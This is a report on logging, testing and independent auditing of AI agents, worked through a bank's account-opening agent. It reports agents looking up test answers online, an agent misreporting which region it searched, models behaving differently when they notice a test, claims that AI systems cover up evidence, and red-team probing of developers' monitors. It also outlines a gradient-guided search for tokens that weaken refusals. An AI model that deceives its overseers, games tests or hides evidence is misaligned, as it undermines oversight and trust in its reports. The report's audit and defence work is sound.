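Recording each step once saves space but can lose evidence. If the application shortens the transcript or replaces early steps with a summary before calling the model, the investigator may not know what the prompt contained. The log can record this with little extra storage by listing which stored messages went into each prompt and in what order.

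### Keeping less without losing the evidence

A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. The common SHA-256 method turns a text of any length into 32 bytes, and changing a single letter produces a completely different hash. The hashes of all 30 prompts in a run add less than 1 KB. *TRACCIA* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial product that uses hashes to let auditors detect changes to a trace.

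An investigator who has only the hash can check whether a copy of a document matches what the agent read, but cannot recover the text from the hash. The comparison fails if the copy differs by even one space. A plain hash also gives weak protection to short, predictable data. There are only about 36,500 possible birth dates in a century, so anyone with the log can hash them all and find the one that matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

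A pointer is a reference to data kept elsewhere. The bank's log could record only the number under which its document store keeps the passport scan. Engineers could then read the log without seeing passports, and the bank would avoid storing 10 GB of duplicate scans a day. An investigator would have to get permission to use the document store, which may take hours or days. If someone has deleted the scan, the investigator won't find it there, and if someone has replaced it, the investigator may examine the wrong one. Storing a hash of the original scan next to the pointer lets the investigator detect a replacement.

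Retention limits delete logs after a fixed time. If the bank keeps text for 30 days, it holds 72 GB, instead of the 876 GB it would accumulate in a year. But an investigation may start after the logs it needs have been deleted. Wu took up to 60 days to find the failures, so a 30-day limit would have erased the record of how the oldest ones began. The bank could keep metadata for a year and text for 90 days, and exempt runs that a monitor has flagged, within whatever limits the law sets.

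Deleting traces selectively is riskier. Siddharth and colleagues built an agent that recommends a rule for which traces to discard and asks the user before applying it. A natural rule is to keep traces with errors or long delays and drop most of the others. That rule would probably drop the trace of the search for Kate Moran, because nothing in it was slow and no call failed. Keeping a random sample of the ordinary traces would preserve some evidence of faults like this if they are common.

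Redaction removes names, passport numbers and other personal details before storage. The Collector can do this for all agents at once. A shared format also saves work because a bank that already redacts its other software's logs can apply the same rules to its agents' spans, although rules that match particular field names will miss personal details stored under private field names.

How the bank redacts names greatly affects what an investigator can learn. If it replaces every name with "REDACTED", the investigator can't see that the agent searched for a different name from the one in the passport. Giving each distinct name its own label reveals the mismatch, because the passport name appears as "Person 1" and the searched name as "Person 2". To keep the labels consistent, the bank has to store a key or a table linking names to labels, and anyone who stole it could identify customers.

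### Which failures can investigators still diagnose?

Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, measured the effects of leaving information out of a log. They generated runs of a simulated agent system that has to update one record, such as an order or a support ticket. In the faulty runs, one part of the system picks a reference to the wrong record. Because the reference is valid, the later steps work normally and update that record. A final check finds the mismatch. The sanctions search for the wrong name is a similar error, but the bank has no such check.

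The benchmark has 216 faulty runs and 96 clean ones. The faults start in nine parts of the system, such as planning, memory or a tool call, with 24 in each. Zhu and Pu made several versions of each run, each with different information removed, and gave them to five language models. They tested whether each model could detect a fault and identify the step where it began.

| What the log contains | Faults detected (F1 score, %) | Exact starting step found |
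|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.3–100 | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata, including tool arguments but not results | 99.5–100 | At most 0.5% |
| Fields compatible with OpenTelemetry or OpenInference | 99.5–100 | At most 0.5% |
| All events, with their content redacted | 78.9–100 | At most 0.5% |
| Only the order, type and status of steps | 82.7–100 | 0% |

With the complete log, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 found the step where the fault began in 97.2% of the faulty runs, while Qwen 3.7 Max found it in 33.8%. With the reduced logs, the models could usually tell that something had gone wrong but almost never where. With the OpenTelemetry-compatible fields, they named the step where the damage appeared instead of the step that caused it in 99% of their answers.

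These results apply to a deployer who keeps only generic fields and expects them to explain a failure. They should not count against OpenTelemetry as a whole, because Zhu and Pu did not test it with the optional recording of prompts and replies switched on. Their test also cannot show whether OpenTelemetry or OpenInference is better, because it used one cautious set of fields for both.

In a second experiment, Zhu and Pu divided the log's contents into seven kinds of information and removed one at a time. Without the decision (the reference that the faulty part had picked), no model found a single starting step. This is largely because the benchmark pairs faulty runs that have different starting steps, and removing the decision makes the two runs in a pair identical. A model could still have got half of them right by guessing between the two starting steps, but the models mostly chose a later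 step, where the reference took effect.

When the table showing which record each reference belonged to was removed, the models found between 9% and 66% of the starting steps. They found 86% to 100% when the log kept only four of the seven kinds: the decision, that table, the names of the agents and steps, and the expected and actual results. Removing tool inputs and changes of state did not worsen the results for four of the five models and sometimes improved them, perhaps because the extra detail drew attention to later steps. This does not show that the bank can delete tool arguments, because in its own log the agent's decision about which name to search for may appear only there.

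Real failures are much harder to trace than the simulated ones. Zhu and Pu also tested 218 failed runs of three public agent systems, with long requests cut to 3,000 characters. The models found the decisive step in only 10% to 24% of cases when the content was included, and in none when it was redacted. A complete log is therefore necessary for this kind of diagnosis but usually not sufficient.

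A model reading a log with too little detail can also confidently blame the wrong component. In some tests, the evidence fitted two starting points equally well, and the models had instructions to say so. Claude Opus 5 still named only one in 12.5% of these cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Asking the models to rule out alternatives first reduced the rate to zero for Opus 5 and 13.9% for Sol, but had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen. It also raised the share of answerable cases that Sol declined to answer from 24% to 34%. An investigator who uses a model to read reduced logs should therefore test it on a few cases with no unique answer.

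### Can a log show why an agent acted?

Finding the step where an agent searched for the wrong name does not explain why it chose that name. Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, argue that one cannot in general recover such reasons reliably from execution logs. Their main example is an agent that investigates a broken database connection. In one run, it checks a server process because it is working through the system layer by layer. In another, it checks the same process because it recognised a code in the error message. The tool call and its result are the same in both runs, so the call alone cannot show which reason the agent had.

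The model's written text may give the reason, but Vispute and Kadam warn that different models phrase the same idea differently, and that a model may not state its reason or may invent one afterwards. They propose that the agent fill in fixed fields at every step, stating what it intended, what it concluded from the result and how this changed its plan. A bank could then search thousands of runs for those in which the agent changed its plan after a failed sanctions search.

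Vispute and Kadam accept that someone could extract reasons from a complete log, but claim that the result would be unreliable and hard to compare across runs. Fixed fields make comparison easier, but the agent writes them itself, so they are no more certain to be true than its other text. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this and list the risks, including invented explanations and plausible entries with no content.

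Their own system illustrates why the execution log remains necessary. An agent reported that it had searched the region "Montreal" when the tool call used "Ashburn". To catch such errors, they record tool calls, shell commands and file changes separately from the agent, in logs it cannot alter, and compare them with what it reported. This detects false accounts of what the agent did, but it can miss false accounts of why.

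An investigator can test a suspected reason for an agent's action by rerunning the step with that factor changed. Suppose the bank suspects that its agent searched for "Kate Moran" because the website form appeared after the passport in the prompt. It can replay the step 20 times with the original prompt and 20 times with the two documents swapped. If the agent picks the wrong name 15 times in the original order and only once in the reverse order, the order is very probably a cause, whatever explanation the agent gives. The prompt at step 10 has 20,000 tokens, so the input costs $0.10 per replay and $4 for all 40, plus the cost of the text the model writes.

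Such a test needs the exact prompt, including the names, and the same model version and settings. The bank cannot recover the prompt from a hash, and a redacted copy may change how the model behaves. If the developer has withdrawn the model, the bank can test only its successor, which may not make the same mistake.

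## How far do shared evaluation harnesses cut the cost of testing?

Replaying a step 40 times to explain a wrong name is a small test, but it comes after the mistake. The bank would rather find these faults before launch, by running its agent through hundreds of invented applications and scoring the results. Much of the software for this would be the same at any other firm, and a shared harness saves the bank from writing that part. The bank still has to pay for running the model and for checking that the scores are right.

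### The parts of a harness

A harness for agents has six parts, which differ in how easily other firms can reuse them:

| Part | What it does in the bank's test | Who can reuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Supplies 200 invented applicants and the correct outcome for each | Firms with similar rules |
| Model adapter | Translates prompts and replies for each provider | Everyone |
| Agent program | Runs the steps and tool calls | The bank only |
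| Sandbox | Isolates the agent and gives it a dummy customer database | Everyone, except for the dummy data |
| Scorer | Compares what the agent did with the correct outcome | Everyone for simple checks, the bank for its own rules |
| Log | Records every run | Everyone |

For each applicant, the harness starts a fresh sandbox, runs the agent, passes the result to the scorer and deletes the sandbox. If applicants shared a sandbox, an account left over from the first could change the result for the second.

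EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built an earlier shared harness, the LM Evaluation Harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) credits it and a similar framework, HELM, with standardising tests of language models. Those tests mostly send a model a prompt and score the text it returns. An agent may also need a browser or a shell, and it often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens per run, so its harness needs an agent program, a sandbox and a way to track costs.

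### Adding a test or a model in Inspect

The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework with ready-made components for testing models. A test in Inspect consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset is usually a table with one column for the prompt and another for the ideal answer or grading instructions. The solver produces the answer, and can be anything from a single call to the model to a complete agent. For a simple question-and-answer test, a programmer writes the table and a few lines of code that select a ready-made solver and scorer.

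The bank's table could have a row for Kate Moran, whose passport and website form give different names. The correct outcome is that the agent searches the sanctions list for the passport name before it opens an account. The bank would also have to supply the dummy database, imitations of its tools and a scorer that checks the order of the steps. These take much longer to write than the table.

Adding a model is easier. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect supports more than 20 model providers, as well as models that run on the user's own machines. If Inspect supports the provider, the bank only has to change the model's name in the command. Otherwise someone has to write an adapter, and the existing tests can then use the new provider.

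A new model can still break an agent program. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents often contain settings specific to one model. When OpenAI removed one setting from two of its models, several agents stopped working.

A companion project, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests. Like a shared log format, a common harness eliminates most of the connecting code, so linking 200 tests to 20 providers takes 220 pieces of code instead of 4,000.

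### Who has switched to it

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own lightweight framework but dropped it after trying Inspect for three months. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo gives duplicated effort as one reason, since every team that builds a framework has to solve the same problems. The UK AI Security Institute quotes Apollo praising "features which would take us months to build ourselves", especially secure sandboxes for agents.

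METR is also moving to Inspect from *Vivaria*, the platform it built for its own evaluations. On Vivaria's web page, METR recommends Inspect for new projects and announces that it is winding down work on new Vivaria features, but it doesn't explain why. Apollo's reasons would apply to METR as well, because an organisation that maintains its own platform pays for every improvement alone.

Shared evaluation tools still cost money to maintain. Arcadia Impact, which runs Inspect Evals, lists METR, the RAND research institute and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies among the project's users, but it still had to appeal for $50,000 to keep the project going while it looked for other funding.

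### What 21,730 runs cost

Kapoor and colleagues built a shared harness for testing agents and used it to run nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000, or $1.84 each, and used more than 2.5 billion tokens.

Before they had the harness, setting up a single benchmark could take a person a week. They report that the harness reduced this to hours, partly because a programmer can connect any agent by wrapping it in one function that takes a task and returns the answers. Suppose an engineer costs $100 an hour and setup takes four hours per benchmark instead of 40:

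| | Separate code for each benchmark | Shared harness |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up nine benchmarks | $36,000 | $3,600 |
| Running the models | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Total | $76,000 | $43,600 |

The harness removes 90% of the engineering cost but only 43% of the total. These figures exclude the cost of building the harness, a large project that later users don't have to repeat. A team that adds a tenth model has hardly any engineering cost left to save and pays mainly for the runs.

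The harness also saves time by running tests on hundreds of rented machines at once. If each of the 21,730 runs took ten minutes, one machine would need about 150 days, while 300 machines would need 12 hours. Total machine-hours stay the same, so the bill hardly changes, but faster results help a bank that wants to test a change before releasing it the next morning.

### What the scores hid

Kapoor and colleagues had a language model search the logs for suspicious behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand. The main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks. Reading them all at seven minutes each would have taken a person about 190 hours.

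In eight cases, agents found the answers to a test online instead of working them out. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. Many benchmarks would give an agent that did this the same score as one that gave up, zero.

Other faults were in the software around the model. In about 40% of failed tasks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. One benchmark required agents to return a blank answer if they were unsure, while the agent program required them to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some agents explained why they had not answered, and the scorer counted the explanation as a wrong answer.

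The most expensive fault was in an agent that came with TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Its prompt contained examples from the test. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after paying for the runs, and had to discard the results. When teams share a harness, one team's discovery of such a fault can save the others the same expense. But a fault that nobody notices also affects everyone who uses the harness, so someone still has to read the logs.

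### Why the remaining bill keeps rising

Models get cheaper every year, which could lower the cost of running tests. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculated the cost of running three benchmarks of science questions, mathematics and programming by multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time. The data cover April 2024 to November 2025.

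The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about five to ten a year, but the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to 18 a year. The newest models cost more to run because they are larger and write out much more reasoning before they answer. If the price of computation falls to a tenth but a slightly better score needs 100 times as much computation, the test costs ten times as much as before. Across all the models in the data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, and the programming benchmark cost thousands of dollars to run on some models.

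The range for the best models is wide partly because Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark. The direction of the trend is more certain than its rate.

Suppose the bank's tests cost $1,000 to run this year. Next year they may cost $100 to $200 if the bank stays at the same level of performance, or $3,000 to $18,000 if it always switches to the best model. When running costs rise, a shared harness saves a smaller share of the total. If the $40,000 bill for the leaderboard tripled, the same engineering savings would reduce the total by 21% instead of 43%.

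Choosing models carefully can save more money than improving the software. In tests by Kapoor and colleagues, a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%. The agent program also affects cost. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of agent program and model cost $171 and another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

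### Automated audits with Petri

With most harnesses, someone has to write out every test. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool, built on Inspect, that needs only a paragraph of instructions. The bank might write: "Play an applicant whose passport name differs from the name on the form. Say that you are late for a flight and press the agent to skip the sanctions search."

A model called the auditor turns the paragraph into a conversation. It plays the applicant, writes the standing instructions for the model under test and makes up the results of that model's tool calls. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. A third model, the judge, then scores the transcript for traits such as deception. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version includes 38 such traits for scoring and more than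 170 ready-made instructions.

Shared harnesses save a lot of engineering time. Anthropic had spent more than an afternoon building a test of whether models rely on their written reasoning, but rebuilding it in Petri took about 15 minutes. Part of the speedup probably came from the researchers already knowing what the finished test should look like.

Meridian Labs gives no dollar figure for a full audit but warns of "a non-trivial API spend" and a running time of a few hours. For a rough estimate, suppose a conversation has 30 turns and each adds 1,000 tokens, half written by the auditor and half by the model under test. Suppose also that the auditor, the model under test and the judge each cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, with stored text at a tenth of the reading price. The auditor and the model under test then cost about $0.74 each per conversation, and the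 judge costs about $0.20 if it writes 2,000 tokens.

Running the 181 instructions in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) would cost about $300 at $1.69 per conversation. Anthropic's published comparison used two auditors and three judges, which produced 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores for each model and would cost about $750 per model on the same assumptions. The real figures could be several times higher, because the auditor reasons before each turn and sometimes repeats part of a conversation.

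Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* lists the turn limit as one of the two main ways to control cost. Without caching, lowering the limit from 30 turns to 15 would cut the tokens the auditor reads from 465,000 to 120,000, because it rereads the conversation at every turn. But a shorter audit can miss misbehaviour that appears only late in a conversation. SimpleAudit's *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*, a competing tool, has a fixed set of scenarios. Its makers say Petri uses about 1.7 times as many tokens per run.

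Checking the results can cost more than producing them. Reading all 362 transcripts would take 42 hours at seven minutes each, and cost about $2,100 at $50 an hour. In practice, researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores and a sample of the others.

Researchers can't rely on the scores alone. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. GPT-5 also judged three OpenAI models more leniently than the other judges did. Anthropic advises researchers to compare models with each other instead of trusting the absolute scores.

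The model under test may also detect that the applicant is fake and behave better than it would with a real one. Messages in one conversation were dated 2024, which a newer model could recognise as implausible. Anthropic rewrote the instructions and added a filter that rejects unrealistic moves by the auditor. These changes reduced how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested, with a median drop of 47%.

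Anthropic handed Petri, an AI test tool, to the non-profit Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wants others to regard Petri's results as neutral, which would be harder if a company that sells models controlled the tool.

### One model, two scores

Two harnesses can produce very different scores on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that OpenAI's newest model had a best score of 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on the same games with its Provider Adapter harness.

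| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harnesses differ in what the model keeps between requests. With the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. With the adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning, and OpenAI's software condenses the conversation when it gets too long. When Astra finished the game with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

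OpenAI had raised the problem before Astra came out, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which describes tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older messages instead of deleting them, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

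OpenAI concludes that evaluators should use these settings because they match how customers use its models. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every provider's model the same minimal conditions. It believes a future model with human-like general intelligence should succeed under those conditions. In its view, the adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its maker designed for it, which is a separate question. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score and labels each one.

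OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize ran the Astra tests itself, so the size of the gap doesn't depend on OpenAI's own reporting. Both positions are reasonable for different purposes. A bank that plans to use Astra with OpenAI's memory features learns more from the adapter score. Someone comparing models from several companies needs one harness for all of them. A laboratory testing for dangerous abilities should try the harness in which the model performs best, because an attacker would do the same.

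Comparing scores from different harnesses can mislead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many articles, including one of TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that its own harness raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. This vendor-reported figure is another reason to attribute a score to the model and harness together.

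### What the bank can reuse

The bank's agent has its own instructions, tools and memory settings, so the bank can't tell from published scores how well it will open accounts. Kapoor and colleagues found that even changing the agent program affects scores. A specialised program beat a general one in 9 of 12 comparisons on a test of reproducing scientific results, and in 11 of 12 on a programming test. The bank can use published scores to choose two or three models to try, but it has to run the final test on its own agent.

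The bank can take the model adapters, the sandbox, the log viewer and the software for parallel runs from Inspect. It can take the auditor, which can play difficult applicants, and the judge from Petri, though the bank must first replace the judge's default traits with its own rules. Petri also lets users connect their own agent program instead of the standard one. The bank has to write the list of applicants and correct outcomes, the dummy database, the imitation tools and the scorer for its own procedures.

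The bank does have one advantage over outside testers because it already has its own instructions, tool descriptions and program code for the auditor to use. Anthropic collected real examples of these to make its audits more realistic. The bank should replace any customer data in its material with invented details.

If writing and checking each of 200 invented applicants takes half an hour, the task set takes 100 hours to build and costs $5,000 at $50 an hour. With caching, running all 200 costs about $208, since each run costs about $0.74 for the agent's reading and $0.30 for a model to read the finished transcript. Because the same application can turn out differently on different days, the bank might run each one five times, for about $1,040, which it can afford to do after every change to the instructions or the model.

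It can't afford enough tests to find every rare fault. If the agent skips the sanctions search in one run in 1,000, regardless of the applicant, 200 test runs have an 82% chance of missing the fault, and 1,000 runs still have a 37% chance. In live use, a fault that rare would affect about ten applicants a day.

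## What do laws and outside auditors need built in, and who pays for it?

A fault that makes the agent skip the sanctions search once in 1,000 runs could pass the bank's tests and go unnoticed for a year, until a regulator asks how a sanctioned person got an account. Besides the bank's own version of events, the regulator will want the logs, some assurance that nobody has edited them, and perhaps a chance to run the agent. An auditor who examines the developer's model may also ask to see its internal values and to talk to the people who trained it. Each of these is far cheaper to provide if someone has prepared for it.

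### A log that shows tampering

A hash stored next to a document reveals a change only if the hash is safe from tampering. Someone who can edit the bank's log can replace both the text and its hash. A hash chain makes this harder because it calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash, so each hash also depends on all the entries before it.

Suppose there are three entries, and a simple code turns each one into a three-digit number. Each new fingerprint comes from multiplying the previous one by 7, adding the entry's number and keeping the last three digits.

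| Entry | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search sanctions list for Ekaterina Moranova | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2. Result: possible match | 907 | 7 × 412 + 907 = 3,791 | 791 |
| 3. Open account | 158 | 7 × 791 + 158 = 5,695 | 695 |

Suppose an employee changes the second entry to "no match", which has the number 330. Its fingerprint should then be 214 instead of 791, so anyone who repeats the calculation will find the mismatch. If the employee also recalculates that fingerprint and the rest of the chain, the log will look consistent but end in 656. An auditor who received the original final number, 695, on the day will know the log has changed.

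The protection therefore depends on both the copy outside the bank and the hash. A forger could easily adjust the third entry until the chain ended in 695 again under the toy arithmetic, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

The chain costs almost nothing. The bank's agent produces about 600,000 spans a day, and their 32-byte fingerprints take up 19 MB, which costs about two cents at the earlier price of $1 per gigabyte. Sending the latest fingerprint to the auditor every hour takes 24 short messages a day. An insider could still rewrite the entries made since the last message, so a bank that worries about this can send messages more often.

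The bank can also delete personal data without breaking the chain. It can store the text and a secret random number elsewhere, and put only a hash of the two combined in the chain. After it deletes the text and the number, the hashes still show how many entries there were and in what order.

A hash chain can't show whether an entry was true when the recorder wrote it, or whether the recorder was running. These gaps matter more when the agent under investigation can reach the recorder. METR argues in a post of 6 October 2026, listed in its *Updates*, that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour and that developers should treat recording tools as critical to security. For the bank, this means running the recorder under an account that the agent can't use.

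### Why sending queries may not be enough

The simplest way to audit a model is to send it prompts and score the replies, which requires only what auditors call black-box access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that this misses too much. It calls for auditors to have white-box access to the model's weights and the values it computes internally, and "outside-the-box" access to documents, data and the developer's own test results.

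One argument for white-box access is that it makes failures easier to find. Suppose an auditor adds 20 tokens to a forbidden request and wants to know which single replacement would most weaken the model's refusal. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are two million possible replacements. An auditor who can only query the model has to guess or try them one by one. White-box access lets the auditor calculate gradients, which estimate how much each small change to the input would affect the output. One forward and one backward pass through the model give a rough ranking of all two million replacements, and the auditor can then test the most promising few hundred.

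A model that refuses to explain how to make a weapon may still have the knowledge. Auditors can test for this with fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. If a small amount of it removes the refusal, they learn what someone who stole the weights could get from the model. The developer's documents save auditors effort, because reading about failed tests helps them decide where to look first.

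Each kind of access needs its own equipment:

| Access | What it allows | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Testing how the model replies | An account with high limits, sometimes with safeguards off |
| Transcripts | Checking what happened in real use | Complete logs, search tools and redaction |
| Internal values | Stronger attacks, probes | An interface that runs the auditor's code on the developer's machines |
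| Fine-tuning | Finding abilities that training has hidden | A separate training service |
| Documents and staff | Checking how the developer trained and tested the model | Reading permissions and employees' time |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any informative audit needs at least query access. Queries produce concrete evidence about the actual system, work whatever is inside the model, and pose less risk to the developer than deeper access. This conflicts with Casper and colleagues less than it seems to, because the minimum may not be enough, and the paper leaves open when an auditor needs more.

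Its most doubtful claim is that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, as they did in Anthropic's audits with Petri, and changing only the harness can change a score substantially, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. An auditor who can only send queries may be measuring the test setup as much as the model, and has few ways to tell the difference.

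Developers have good reasons to hesitate. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't get them back, and the thief can run the model without a monitor. Attackers also target auditors. METR reported in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. The developer can keep the weights on its own machines and let the auditor's code run there, returning only the results. It can also require auditors to work on its premises and bind them by contract. These measures address most of the concern about theft, but they let the developer watch the auditor work. The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them.

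Most of this is a fixed cost. An interface for running outside code on a model takes a lot of engineering for the first auditor and much less for the second. A developer that has built one for its own safety researchers has already done most of that engineering.

### What METR asks for

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, METR set out what investigators need. According to The Decoder, it wants them to be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident in its original environment, and interview staff. One of METR's questions is whether particular training runs taught the model to misbehave. To find out when the behaviour first appeared, investigators would have to run checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. They can't do this work if the developer has deleted its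 checkpoints or transcripts to save space. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

On 14 October 2026, METR proposed terms for regular risk assessments as well. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish on time, and be open about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

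According to a second-hand account, METR wants enough computing capacity for about 400 million input tokens a minute. At this rate, a tester could run the bank's agent 430 times a minute, or process the 2.5 billion tokens of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in a little over six minutes. Auditors need high rate limits because they have little time. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen lists three weeks for METR's tests of GPT-5, two weeks for its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and eight days for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5.

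The bill depends on how much of the limit the auditor uses. The table assumes three weeks of testing at $5 per million tokens read. The last column assumes 90% of the tokens repeat earlier text and cost a tenth of the normal price.

| Average use of the limit | Tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 121 billion | $600,000 | $115,000 |
| 10% | 1.2 trillion | $6.0 million | $1.1 million |
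| 100% | 12.1 trillion | $60 million | $11.5 million |

Testers are unlikely to make full use of their access around the clock, because they spend much of their time reading results and fixing their setup. A more plausible range is $115,000 to $6 million, plus the charge for the text the model writes. The developer's own cost is probably lower, since list prices normally include a margin. But if its machines are already running at capacity, every token that goes to an auditor is one it can't sell or use for research.

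By comparison, six evaluators, each paid a hypothetical $300,000 a year, would cost about $104,000 for the three weeks, so computing would cost about as much as the evaluators even at the bottom of its range.

### What developers have allowed so far

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment of its models. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's.

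Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. These terms meet much of what METR proposed the day before, but not everything Casper and colleagues asked for. Without customer data, METR can't check how the model behaves when a bank uses it.

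Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers. In the first, evaluators carry out a narrow investigation and need approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. In the second, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the third.

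An earlier review gives some idea of how publication rights matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal report when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more evidence, including internal data and interviews with researchers. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that evidence had been redacted, and list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

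According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. That argument is plausible for a study of what makes AI research faster. It also suits a company that competes on speed, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason influenced the redactions. McCandlish described the assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators' work, so it is a poor guide to how the newer promise of narrow redactions will work in practice.

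Auditors with deep access can sometimes publish their findings without heavy redaction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Except where METR notes otherwise in the report, the redacted information was not important to its conclusions. The report covered the risk of agents misbehaving inside the companies, and evidence about that is probably less useful to a competitor.

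OpenAI has allowed a narrower kind of audit. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking its monitoring system and found gaps in coverage, which OpenAI then began fixing. A METR employee had spent three weeks on Anthropic's internal monitoring in March and also found new weaknesses. If each person costs $300,000 a year, the OpenAI exercise took about $35,000 of labour. Testing whether a monitor works seems to be one of the cheapest audits available, and it doesn't require the developer to hand over its weights.

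### Who pays the auditor

In accounting, the company usually pays its auditor. METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, although developers give it free access and tokens. Donors cover its other costs. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, enough to keep it from depending on any one developer for salaries.

Anthropic says that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. The second condition is hard to meet. If the free tokens in the table above really are worth millions of dollars, a developer can end the work by withdrawing them, without cutting anyone's salary. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers, which concerns experts who spoke to Reuters. A rule that guaranteed access to any qualified auditor would remove much of this pressure on evaluators, whoever paid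 for the tokens.

The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would require auditors of AI systems to enrol with a state agency and would let the public report misconduct by auditors. Developers would not need to install any monitoring tools to comply.

The number of auditors may be a tighter limit than money. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. The workload supports his argument, since reading every internal transcript that Anthropic's monitors flag would take about 290 people. Six could read about 2% of those transcripts. They could have models do most of the reading, as METR did after the Hugging Face incident, but then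 they would have to check the models.

### What European law requires

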